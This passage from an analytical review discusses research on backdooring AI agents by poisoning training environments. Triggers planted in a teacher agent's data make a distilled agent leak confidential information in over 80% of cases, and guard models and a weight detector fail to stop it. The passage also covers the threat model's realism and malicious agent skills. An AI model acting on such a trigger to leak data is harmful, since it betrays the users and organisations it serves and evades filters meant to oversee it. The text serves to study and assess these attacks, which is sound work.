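4. The cheaper agent later encounters the trigger and repeats the malicious action.

The researchers tested environment poisoning with 200 poisoned examples among 4,000 from a simulated shop, and 1,242 among 54,000 from a web-browsing test. They report that a small number of poisoned examples could make an agent leak confidential information more than 80% of the time. Four models designed to block harmful behaviour and one detector that examined the weights failed to prevent the leaks.

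This threat model is more realistic than most, because the attacker wants data worth stealing and never accesses the training set. Carlini and colleagues had already found ways around needing direct access to the training process, so the model isn't quite as new as Boisvert and colleagues suggest when they write that all earlier work assumed such access. The poisoned shares, 5% and 2.3%, are also high for an outsider. A teacher agent exploring the open web would rarely visit one person's pages that often, though it might if the attacker controlled a popular tool.

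An attacker whose page can fool the teacher might also fool the finished agent without poisoning anything. The backdoor's advantage is that the trigger alone is enough to make the finished agent misbehave, so a filter that looks for malicious instructions may find none. This advantage will matter more as such filters improve.

Criminals can already reach agents more easily by publishing malicious "skills", add-ons that give an agent instructions or code for a task, than by training a backdoor. Matsuoka cites a 2026 study of 98,380 public skills that confirmed 157 were malicious and attributed just over half of those to one person or group. That is 0.16% of the skills, about four times the rate of malicious models in the broad scans of Hugging Face, though the methods differ. Most thieves will have little reason to train a backdoor until malicious skills become harder to publish.
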